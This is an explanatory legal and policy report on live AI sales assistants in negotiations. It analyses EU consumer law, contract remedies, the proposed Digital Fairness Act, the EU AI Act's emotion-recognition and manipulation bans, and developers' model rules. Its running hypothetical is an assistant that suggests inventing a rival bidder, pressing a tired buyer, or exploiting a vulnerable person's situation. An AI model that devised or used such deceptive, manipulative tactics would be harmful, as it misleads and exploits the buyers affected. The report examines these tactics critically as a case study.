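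Articles 8 and 9 ban aggressive practices, including "undue influence". This means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Authorities must consider the timing, place and persistence of the pressure, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement", such as a recent death in the family.

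This test identifies manipulation better than exploitation. The stranded buyer described earlier, who pays $22,000 to reach a hospital by morning, has suffered a misfortune that the dealer knows about, but that misfortune may not have impaired the buyer's judgement.

The EU's Court of Justice considered time pressure in *Orange Polska* (2019). A phone company's couriers brought contracts to customers' homes, and the customers had to decide whether to sign while the courier was there. The court ruled that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if the courier added pressure, for example by saying that any delay would mean worse terms later.

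Most of these tests depend on how a practice would affect the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca* (2024) that cognitive biases may impair even this consumer's decisions. When a practice affects an identifiable group who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, authorities judge it by its effect on an average member of that group, but being tired doesn't clearly put someone in such a group.

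The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive helps with that problem by suggesting that authorities can judge a highly personalised practice from the viewpoint of the one person it targeted. It also warns that using information about a particular consumer's vulnerabilities may amount to undue influence. Both points are closely relevant to a live assistant, but the guidance doesn't bind courts.

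A dealer could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on AI agents. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that consumer law applies to an agent's conduct just as it applies to a person's. Fines can reach 10% of global turnover, according to TLT's *Agentic AI CMA publishes guidance on consumer law and DMCCA risks*. The guidance concerns AI that acts by itself, so the case for holding the dealer responsible is even stronger when an employee says what the AI suggests.

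### Remedies in contract law

Regulators can fine a dealer, but a buyer may mainly want the money back or the sale cancelled. Contract law provides several ways to seek either.

Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to make a contract. The alleged facts in *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952) are very close to the example of the invented rival bidder. A Massachusetts landlord allegedly told a tenant that somebody else had offered a much higher rent, and the tenant agreed to match it. The tenant later claimed the offer was fictitious. The state's highest court allowed the tenant to sue for deceit and refused to treat the statement as ordinary sales talk.

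US courts are usually more tolerant of a bluff about the speaker's own limit, such as "I can't go below seventeen," than of a lie about an outside event. Even the American Bar Association's model ethics rules for lawyers say that a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily aren't material facts. Defenders of bluffing would draw roughly the same line, since everyone expects bluffs about limits.

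Winning such a case doesn't guarantee much money. Suppose the invented bidder raises the price from $16,000 to $17,500. A common measure of damages compares what the buyer paid with what the car is worth. If an equally good car costs $18,000 elsewhere, the buyer has lost nothing by that measure:

$17,500 − $18,000 = −$500

The buyer's real loss is the $1,500 they would have kept if the salesperson had told the truth. In *Clef Aquitaine v Laporte* (2000), the English Court of Appeal let a distributor recover that kind of loss. The distributor had made a profit on its contracts, but would have negotiated lower prices without the other side's lies. A buyer who cannot recover the difference might still be able to cancel the sale.

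A court can set aside a contract for undue influence even if no one lied. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California teacher had been arrested, questioned by police, and gone about 40 hours without sleep. Two school officials came to his home and told him to resign at once or face dismissal and publicity. He signed. The appeals court allowed him to challenge the resignation and listed signs of excessive persuasion, such as an unusual time or place, a demand to finish immediately, several persuaders against one person, and no chance to consult an adviser. A buyer who has spent a long evening at a dealership has a much weaker case, but it would be stronger if the salesperson had also said "there's no time to call your brother."

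A contract is unconscionable if it is too unfair for a court to enforce. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), a shop sold household goods on credit under a contract that let it take back everything a customer had bought if they missed payments on the latest item. A federal appeals court said a contract may be unconscionable when one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. The buyer who pays $17,500 has a meaningful choice, because a similar car is available for $18,000. The stranded buyer has a better argument, but courts rarely cancel a sale over price alone.

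### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to negotiate the proposal before it can become law. In Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026), the law professor Christoph Busch calls the proposal the largest reform of EU consumer law in 20 years. The same article cites a timetable under which all of the Act's rules would apply by 2030.

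The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the directive, which the 27 member states each implement through their own laws, with one regulation that applies directly throughout the EU. It would keep the substance of the directive, including the rules on misleading and aggressive practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that the main reason for the change is enforcement, because the Commission can directly enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements that affect much of the EU.

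Despite its name, the Act would cover face-to-face selling. Its full title refers to the "offline and digital single market", and the rules it takes over from the directive would still apply in a showroom. However, the new dark-pattern rule would apply only to online interfaces. Article 10 would ban any trader from designing or running one in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise seriously distort their economic behaviour. This goes further than the Digital Services Act because it covers every trader, not only platforms.

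A new EU list would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances, including false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The Commission could add others without a new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome that power but object that it covers only digital practices. If live assistants made a new spoken tactic common, the Commission could not use this power to ban it.

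The proposal does less to address personalised exploitation of weaknesses. Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data, which would probably include estimating the most a buyer will pay. It is less clear that a price reached by haggling counts as a personalised price. The certainty requirement would also make the ban harder to apply. In the earlier example, about two thirds of the assistant's "anxious" alerts were wrong, so a dealer could argue that an alert was weak evidence of vulnerability, and a less accurate detector would strengthen that defence.

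According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising omits that ban.

The test of vulnerability would also change. It would cover disability, age and credulity, as well as a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues approve because this recognises that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, is more critical in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, arguing that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how a person responds to pressure, and that the proposal leaves people to do too much to protect themselves. The car buyer's case would probably depend on whether their circumstances were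 serious enough. A parent who has been awake for two nights with a sick child might qualify, but someone at the end of a normal working day probably wouldn't.

Articles 26 and 27 concern AI agents that make contracts for consumers. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Article 3 defines an automated system as software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention. Companies offering such systems would have to let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. These rules would not cover the salesperson's assistant, which works for the trader and makes no contracts.

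Among other critics, three retail associations ask lawmakers to focus on enforcement and avoid "unnecessary new burdens for compliant businesses", according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Before the proposal came out, academics had asked for a change more relevant to live assistants. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommended revising the directive's general test of unfairness to address the exploitation of "digital asymmetry", the advantage a company gets from its data and technology. Such a rule could have applied to the assistant itself, regardless of what it suggested. The Commission kept the substance of the existing test.

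### Three suggestions in the car sale

The table shows how the main rules would probably apply to three of the assistant's suggestions.

| Suggestion | Dark-pattern rules | EU directive | US contract law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a rival bidder | Do not apply | Unlawful | Misrepresentation |
| Press a tired buyer | Do not apply | Depends on the pressure | Lawful unless extreme |
| Open at $19,500 | Do not apply | Lawful without a false claim | Lawful without a false claim |

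"Another buyer's coming at four with $17,500" is a false statement about how long the car will be available, so it probably falls under the directive's list of banned practices. It would also be a misleading act. A buyer can't easily prove that the other buyer doesn't exist, but an authority can require the dealer to produce evidence for the claim.

The directive doesn't require proof that the salesperson meant to deceive. On Noggle's account, a salesperson who sincerely believed what the assistant said would not be a manipulator, but the dealership would still have broken the law. In US contract law, even an innocent misrepresentation can let a buyer cancel the contract if the false claim was important to the deal.

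Pressing the tired buyer is the most uncertain case. Politely asking for a signature once is probably lawful, as *Orange Polska* suggests. The pressure is more likely to be unlawful if the salesperson keeps asking after the buyer wants to leave, or says the price will go up tomorrow. A buyer who signs in a showroom has no general right to withdraw under EU law, because the 14-day withdrawal period covers only contracts made at a distance or away from the trader's premises.

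The assistant could make this case easier to prove. A salesperson who notices a buyer yawning leaves no record of it. If the software logs "buyer sounds tired, ask now" at 8:40 and the salesperson asks at 8:41, the log is evidence that the dealership knew about the tiredness and tried to use it. A dealer might prefer an assistant that gives only the prompt "ask now". Courts would then have to decide whether a trader is aware of something that only its software has detected. They should probably say yes, because otherwise a dealer could avoid liability by hiding the reason from its own staff. But if the alert was wrong and the buyer wasn't tired, the tactic may not have impaired the buyer's judgement, and the directive might not apply despite the dealer's intention.

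Opening at $19,500 is lawful under all these rules. Traders can ask any price, and an asking price isn't a claim about what the car is worth. *Compass Banca* leaves room to argue that anchoring exploits a cognitive bias, but a court that accepted this would make almost all haggling legally doubtful. The opening offer becomes unlawful if the trader adds a false reason for it. For example, saying "These usually go for nineteen-five" is a misleading act if similar cars usually sell for $16,000.

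The Digital Fairness Act would change little in these cases. Inventing a rival bidder would still be unlawful, and the opening price would still be lawful. The new vulnerability test might help the tired buyer.

### Business buyers and consumers with AI

If the buyer were a plumbing company that needed a van, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive would not apply, because it protects only consumers. The proposed Act has the same limit. Some countries go further, including Germany, whose law against unfair competition also protects businesses from misleading and aggressive practices. Elsewhere, a company would rely mainly on contract law. Inventing a bidder would still be misrepresentation, but a court would be slower to accept that a business had suffered undue influence or lacked a meaningful choice.

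Now suppose the buyer has the earpiece and the salesperson has no help. The assistant suggests falsely claiming that another dealership has offered the same car for $15,000. Consumer law doesn't stop the buyer from making this claim, because it regulates traders. Contract law applies to both sides, so a dealer who cut the price because of the lie could in principle sue for misrepresentation. Few would sue over $1,000, and a careful salesperson would ask to see the other offer before cutting the price.

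The company that sells the assistant to the buyer is itself a trader. If it took payments from certain dealerships and secretly steered buyers towards them, it could be misleading its own customers. Busch, cited by Dolejš, says one purpose of the proposed rules on AI agents is to stop them becoming "double agents". Those rules would apply if the buyer's AI could agree to the purchase, and a law firm cited by Dolejš thinks they would apply even if the buyer had to approve each purchase. An assistant that only gives advice would probably fall outside them, leaving the buyer to rely on the general rules on misleading practices.

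## The EU AI Act on emotion recognition and manipulation

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems. Unlike consumer law, it can therefore apply when nobody in the conversation is a consumer, as in a pay negotiation or a deal between two companies. The Act bans a short list of AI practices, puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems and requires disclosure for some others.

A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system in a professional capacity. If the car sale took place in the EU, the company selling the live assistant would be the provider and the dealership would be the deployer. The salesperson would be neither, because they use the assistant under the dealership's control. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output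 in the EU.

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how it interprets the bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. Biometric data is data that software extracts from someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice, posture or typing rhythm. Unlike the GDPR, the Act doesn't require this data to identify anyone, so inferring a buyer's emotions or intentions from the pitch of their voice counts.

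Inferring emotions from written text doesn't count as emotion recognition under the Act. The Commission's example is software that infers emotions from an article's wording to describe its tone. An assistant that works only from a transcript of the buyer's speech is probably outside the definition too, because the transcript leaves out pitch, speed and loudness. This case is less obvious, since the text comes from a voice. A model that analyzes the audio for signs of emotion is inside the definition.

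Developers could therefore avoid the emotion rules with little loss of accuracy by analyzing a speaker's words instead of their voice. In the tests on monologues described earlier, software judged how positive or negative a speaker seemed better from the words than from the voice.

The word "intentions" could matter as much as "emotions" in a negotiation. Software that inferred from a buyer's voice that they had already decided to buy would fall within the definition. It is less clear whether the most a buyer would pay counts as an "intention". An estimate of that limit based only on the buyer's offers and stated budget wouldn't use biometric data.

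The Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. Its example is a system that detects tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents, but the exclusion isn't limited to safety systems. An assistant that tells the salesperson "buyer sounds tired, ask now" is therefore not doing emotion recognition, though it would be if it said the buyer sounded anxious. The buyer has at least as much reason to object to the fatigue alert, but only the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation are likely to cover it.

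Detecting an obvious expression or gesture doesn't count as emotion recognition either. Software can detect a smile without meeting the definition, unless it infers that the person is happy. A developer might try to use this exclusion by replacing "anxious" with "voice raised, speaking faster" and letting the salesperson draw the conclusion. That might work for changes anyone could hear, but a rise in pitch too small for a person to notice isn't obvious.

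The European Commission says that calling an emotion an "attitude" doesn't exempt a system from the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition, so a system that detects an "angry attitude" from biometric data is still covered. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports the same warning in the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

### The ban in workplaces and education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers doubted that the technology was reliable and worried about its use where one side has power over the other. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission argues that it should cover only systems that use such data, like the Act's other emotion rules. If a court disagreed, the ban could also cover software that infers employees' emotions from their emails.

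The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include any physical or virtual space where people do tasks for an employer or another organisation, such as a shop, a car or a video call. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job candidates as well as employees.

Whether emotion recognition software is legal can depend on whose emotions it analyses. A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but Article 5(1)(f) doesn't stop it from tracking customers' anger or impatience. The Commission suggests that this could help staff cope with angry callers. A salesperson could also use the same reading to decide when to press for a higher price, and this particular ban wouldn't prevent that.

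An assistant used to read a car buyer's mood also picks up the salesperson's voice. If it rated the salesperson's mood too, the dealership could break the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace. The Commission allows emotion recognition for an employee's own training, provided that the results don't reach human resources or affect the person's job. It also accepts that a system aimed at other people will sometimes pick up employees, such as security staff at a football stadium. The deployer must take precautions and make sure the employees aren't harmed as a result. An assistant that occasionally mistook the salesperson's voice for the buyer's would probably be lawful on that basis.

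A similar allowance applies to teaching. A business school could use emotion recognition in a negotiation role-play if the results couldn't affect students' grades, but it couldn't use the same software to monitor their attention in a lecture.

The Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device, and monitoring employees for stress, burnout or depression doesn't qualify. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the safety exception to prevent theft or fraud. The employer could measure the anxiety of someone operating dangerous machinery, but couldn't then use the data to assess that person's work.

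Neither exception fits an ordinary negotiation. The closest case is an autistic employee who uses emotion recognition to understand colleagues, which the Commission accepts as a medical reason. Even then, the employer couldn't use the system's data in a pay negotiation.

### High-risk duties and the duty to inform

Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban is high-risk under Annex III. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, give deployers clear information and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign people to oversee the system.

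These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The most important change, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems of this kind. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Until then, the high-risk rules don't stop a dealership from using an "anxious" alert that nobody has tested on car buyers.

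The duties may not help the buyer much even once they apply. They should make emotion recognition more accurate, which would prevent some of the harm from false alerts. But more accurate alerts could also make it easier to exploit a buyer who really is anxious.

A dealership could also become a provider by accident. If it took a general-purpose voice model that wasn't classed as high-risk and set it up to read buyers' emotions, it would change the system's intended purpose. Under the Act, the dealership would then be the provider of a high-risk system and have all of a provider's duties.

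Under Article 50(3), deployers of emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it, whether the software analyses them live or from a recording. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation didn't postpone it. Deployers don't have to say what the software is for, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says in its *Update on AI transparency in advertising* that a visible sign at a shop entrance may be enough.

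The buyer might therefore see a sign saying "We use emotion recognition" without learning that it helps the dealer negotiate the price. The GDPR should fill that gap, because it requires the dealership to state what the emotion recognition is for. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that informing the buyer doesn't make the practice lawful, because the bans in Article 5 still apply.

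An assistant that detected only tiredness, or worked only from a transcript, would probably not trigger Article 50(3) at all.

### Whether the buyer must learn that an AI is involved

If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) requires its provider to design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This would cover a chatbot negotiating with the buyer, but probably not an assistant that speaks only to the salesperson, because the Commission says the AI must communicate with the person directly, not through a human intermediary, for the requirement to apply.

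In July 2026, the Commission published more detailed guidelines, which give the example of customer support staff who use AI to help them answer requests. Article 50(1) doesn't apply to those conversations. But Gleiss Lutz notes that this holds only if a human actually reviewed the particular output and sent it as the customer's main point of contact. It isn't enough that a human could have reviewed it.

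A salesperson who hears "brakes replaced March" and works it into a conversation easily meets that condition, but one who repeats whole sentences as they arrive, like the woman who spoke a chatbot's replies in the echoborg experiments, may not. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* compares this with the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which companies can't avoid by having an employee copy and paste what the AI suggests.

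Lexgo also explains that the comparison is imperfect because the GDPR rule concerns who really makes a decision, while Article 50(1) concerns who is at the other end of the conversation. A buyer is still talking to a person even if the salesperson adds nothing of their own. Courts could reasonably decide either way, but in most sales the salesperson will contribute enough that the buyer has no right under Article 50(1) to be told about the AI.

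### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) applies anywhere, not only in workplaces and schools, and doesn't depend on biometric data. It bans an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
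- That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques often exploit biases or weaknesses, and they can count as manipulative even when the person notices them but can't resist. This definition is broader than the philosophical view that manipulation must be hidden. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

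In one of the Commission's examples, which is close to the car sale, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, but it treats analysing customers' emotions with their knowledge, to give them better support, as persuasion.

An AI that invents a rival bidder gives false information, but it isn't always using a deceptive technique. The Commission says that incidental false statements by generative AI may not count, especially if the provider has warned users about them and built in safeguards. In the car sale, however, the warning would reach the salesperson, not the buyer being deceived. An assistant that had learned to invent bidders because they raise prices would be more likely to fall under the ban, since the Commission counts deception that a system learns in training, even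 if nobody intended it.

To decide whether an AI system has distorted someone's behaviour, authorities usually ask how an average person in the affected group would respond, as in consumer law. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider the particular person targeted. This should help a buyer whose opponent used an AI assistant to adapt every reply to them.

If the buyer objects that they paid too much, the dealer's reply that the buyer wanted the car anyway would be weak, because under EU consumer law a decision about a purchase includes its terms. Agreeing to $17,500 instead of $16,000 can therefore be a decision the buyer would not otherwise have made.

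Most claims about a car sale would probably fail on the Act's requirement of significant harm. The harm can be financial, but the Act doesn't set an amount. The Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. Losing $1,500 on a car is unpleasant for most buyers but may not count as significant. If the same tactic pushed someone into a loan they couldn't repay, the case would be much stronger.

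Small losses across many sales are harder to assess. An assistant that cost each of 10,000 buyers $1,500 would cost them $15 million in total. The Commission says scale matters, but also that the effect on each individual must be significant. This seems to prevent an authority from adding up small losses to meet the threshold, even though a widely used sales assistant would be likely to cause losses of this kind. Consumer law has no such threshold, so it will usually be more useful to the car buyer.

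### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts a person's behaviour, or aims to, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require proof that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

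Many of the weaknesses a live assistant might detect, such as tiredness or worry about a child, aren't on the Act's list of vulnerabilities. The Commission says that loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it. The stranded buyer who has to reach a hospital by morning is in a desperate situation, but probably not a listed one.

Unemployment and heavy debt can count as vulnerabilities, even if temporary. Suppose the buyer mentions having just lost their job, and the assistant suggests offering a loan with low initial payments and a very high total cost. That would be close to the Commission's example of an algorithm that targets people in severe financial difficulty with predatory loans. In another of the Commission's examples, an AI system targets older people with reduced cognitive capacity with unnecessary insurance. A dealer's assistant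 could similarly target them with an extended warranty they don't need.

An assistant that uses a weakness not listed in Article 5(1)(b) could still break the ban on manipulation. The definition of exploitative coaching isn't limited to a list of weaknesses, so it covers much more than Article 5(1)(b) does.

### Whether an AI deploys a technique that a person voices

It is unsettled whether Article 5(1)(a) applies when a salesperson repeats an AI's suggestions to a buyer. The article covers an AI system that "deploys" a manipulative technique, but here the buyer hears only the salesperson. The Commission's examples of manipulation mostly involve systems that reach people directly, such as chatbots, toys and advertising, and none involves a person relaying what the AI suggests.

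The dealer could argue that the assistant only gives advice and the salesperson chooses whether to follow it. On this view, the salesperson deploys the technique, just as they would after reading about it in a sales manual. The Commission gives this argument some support by saying that authorities should interpret the Article 5 bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines.

However, the ban also covers the "use" of a system, which the Commission interprets broadly enough to include building AI into a company's services and processes. A provider whose product supplies lines for salespeople to repeat can also hardly call it unforeseeable that they repeat them. If the ban did not protect customers who hear the AI's lines from a salesperson, a company could avoid it by paying someone to read out what its chatbot wrote.

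Whether the AI deployed the manipulative technique may depend on how much of the manipulation it carries out itself. In the earlier example of unwitting manipulation, the assistant detects that the buyer is tired and tells the salesperson to ask for the signature now, without saying why. The AI has done everything that makes the influence manipulative, so it is natural to say that it deployed the technique.

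The argument is weaker if the salesperson knows the rival bidder doesn't exist and repeats the lie anyway. If the salesperson believes the bidder exists, the AI is the only source of the deception, which makes the argument stronger.

The Commission also expects providers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable misuse, such as adding safeguards and excluding banned uses in their terms. Deployers must not bypass those safeguards. A provider that advertises its assistant as a way to find a customer's weak moments would struggle to argue that it hadn't foreseen that use.

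### Five negotiations

In each case in the table, one side's assistant secretly infers the other side's emotions from their voice.

| Who reads whom | Workplace ban | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Duty to inform since August 2026 | Manipulation and exploitation bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer reads a buyer | Does not apply | Apply | Applies | Unsettled; harm often too small |
| Employer reads an employee in a pay talk | Banned | Cannot make it lawful | Cannot make it lawful | Could also apply; unsettled |
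| Recruiter reads a candidate | Banned | Cannot make it lawful | Cannot make it lawful | Could also apply; unsettled |
| Company reads a supplier's salesperson | Unsettled; probably does not apply | Apply unless banned | Applies unless banned | Unsettled; harm often too small |
| Tenant privately reads a landlord | Does not apply | Provider only | Does not apply | Provider only; unsettled |

The dealer is already breaking the law by not informing the buyer. If the dealer put up a sign, the workplace ban still wouldn't apply, and whether using the assistant was legal would depend on what it did with the emotion estimates.

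Employers and recruiters can't avoid the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace by telling people about the system or getting their consent. An assistant that analyzes only the words would probably avoid this ban. But if it evaluates job candidates, it can still be high-risk, because Annex III also covers employment.

The supplier's salesperson is the hardest case. Read literally, the ban could apply to them, because they are at work and the Commission's definition of a workplace isn't limited to premises that their own employer controls. The exception for employees whom a system picks up incidentally wouldn't apply, because the salesperson is the person whose emotions the customer wants to read.

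But the ban is meant to protect people from those who have power over them at work or in education. The customer doesn't employ the salesperson and can't promote or dismiss them. The Commission's instruction to interpret the bans narrowly also supports allowing the customer to use emotion recognition. The argument for applying the ban would be stronger if the salesperson were self-employed and depended on this customer for most of their income.

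The tenant does not have a deployer's duties because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. The company that supplies the assistant is still responsible as a provider. A landlord who used the same assistant on the tenant would probably not be exempt, because the Commission considers an activity professional if it brings someone regular economic benefit.

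The tenant could also lose the exemption for personal activity. The Commission says that criminal activities are never purely personal, and secretly recording a private conversation is a crime in Germany. A tenant there who recorded the landlord without permission might therefore be subject to the AI Act. An assistant that analysed the voice without recording it might avoid that problem.

An employee who secretly uses an assistant to read their manager's emotions in a pay negotiation may not be exempt either. The employee is bargaining for personal benefit, but the negotiation is part of their working life, and the manager is at work too. The ban could then apply to the weaker party, which seems contrary to its purpose.

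### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking an Article 5 ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For failing to inform people under Article 50, it is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A dealership with an annual turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €1.4 million for a banned practice and up to €600,000 for failing to inform buyers about emotion recognition.

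National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. A buyer is unlikely to complain about an assistant they didn't know about, so an investigation may have to start with an employee or a competitor. When the duty to inform took effect in August 2026, Germany's enforcement law was still going through the legislative process, according to Gleiss Lutz.

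As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reported fines under Article 5, though authorities may have unannounced cases. The best-known enforcement so far concerns other parts of the Act. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. According to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, the Commission wrote to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September. It asked them about safety, security and copyright, not about software that reads customers' emotions.

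## What AI developers' rules say about the other party

An AI model could refuse to suggest a tactic even where the law permits it or nobody enforces the law. The developer's rules largely determine what the model should refuse, and most of the rules on manipulation protect the person the model is talking to. A live assistant talks to the salesperson but might help manipulate the buyer.

### The buyer in Claude's constitution

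Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training but admits that Claude may not always live up to it. Claude's principals, the parties it acts for, are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. If a live assistant ran on Claude, the company selling the assistant would be the operator and the salesperson it helps would be the user.

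The buyer would be a non-principal, someone in the conversation Claude does not act for. Anthropic wants Claude to care about such people's wellbeing but not to take orders from them. If the buyer said "whoever's listening, tell him to take fifteen", Claude should treat the remark as information, not as an instruction.

The most specific protections in Anthropic's constitution are for users. By default, an operator can't have Claude manipulate users against their own interests, for example by "creating false urgency" or "exploiting emotions". An operator also can't have Claude help break consumer protection law at users' expense. In the car sale, though, the user is the salesperson, so these rules protect the salesperson rather than the consumer buying the car.

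Whether Claude should help a user deceive someone else depends on its principles on avoiding harm, not its honesty rules. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, but that this standard covers only "Claude's own assertions". A line Claude writes for a salesperson isn't its own assertion, and neither is a persuasive essay it writes at a user's request.

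The same lie can therefore fall under different rules depending on how the AI is helping. A delegate that invented a rival bidder while bargaining directly with the buyer would break the honesty rules, while an advisor that suggested the lie to its user would be helping with someone else's lie. The advisor would break the honesty rules if it misled its own user. For example, if Claude tells a salesperson "another buyer at four" and the salesperson wrongly believes Claude has checked the calendar, Claude has deceived the salesperson.

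Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" in a negotiation without representing their interests. This is clear enough for a delegate, which speaks to the other party itself. An advisor never speaks to the buyer, so it has no chance to be honest with them, and the buyer's protection depends on what "considerate" means. It would be odd to call an assistant considerate if it helped someone frighten the buyer, but it is unclear from the term how much pressure is too much.

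### Weighing the harm in the car sale

Askell and Carlsmith list eight factors that affect how much weight Claude should give a possible harm. The table shows how each one applies to the suggestion to invent a rival bidder.

| Factor | The invented bidder |
|---|---|
| Probability of harm | High, because the line works only by misleading the buyer |
| Difference Claude makes | Small, because salespeople already know the trick |
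| Severity | Perhaps $1,500, and hard to recover |
| Number of people affected | One per sale, but thousands across all dealerships |
| Direct cause | No, because the salesperson says the line |
| Consent | None from the buyer |
| Claude's responsibility | High if it made the bidder up, low if the dealer misled it |
| Vulnerability | Higher if the buyer is tired, frightened or short of money |

This test is stricter than the EU AI Act in one way, because it counts how many people are affected. Under the Act, many small losses may never add up to significant harm.

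Claude is supposed to weigh these harms against the benefits, and a simple sum of money can make the lie look harmless. Suppose that without it the car sells for $16,000. With it, 30% of buyers pay $17,500, 20% leave, and the rest still pay $16,000. The average effects, using these invented figures, are:

Buyer: 0.3 × (−$1,500) + 0.2 × (−$2,000) = −$850

Dealer: 0.3 × $1,500 + 0.2 × (−$2,000) = +$50

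Together, the dealer and buyers lose $800 per sale, all from deals that fail. If no buyers left, the dealer would gain exactly what buyers lost, so a model that only added up dollars would have no reason to refuse. The case against the lie would have to rest on the other factors, particularly the buyer's lack of consent.

Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without being asked. Askell and Carlsmith compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, and consider the first more to blame. This matters for live assistants because they give most of their advice unprompted. A salesperson who switches the assistant on may not want to lie, so Claude would have less excuse for suggesting an invented rival buyer than if the salesperson had asked for one.

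### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it has revised at least three times since October 2025. The December 2025 and August 2026 revisions mostly concerned teenagers or made minor clarifications, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

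Two of those values could help the buyer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes considering foreseeable consequences, and that acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following social and professional norms. Advice on how to bargain with a buyer affects that buyer. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and the model takes its directions from developers and users, and the buyer is neither of these.

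Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found them similar in practice. OpenAI had not changed its red lines, which are its most basic commitments, or the order of authority, in which its fixed rules override developers and developers override users.

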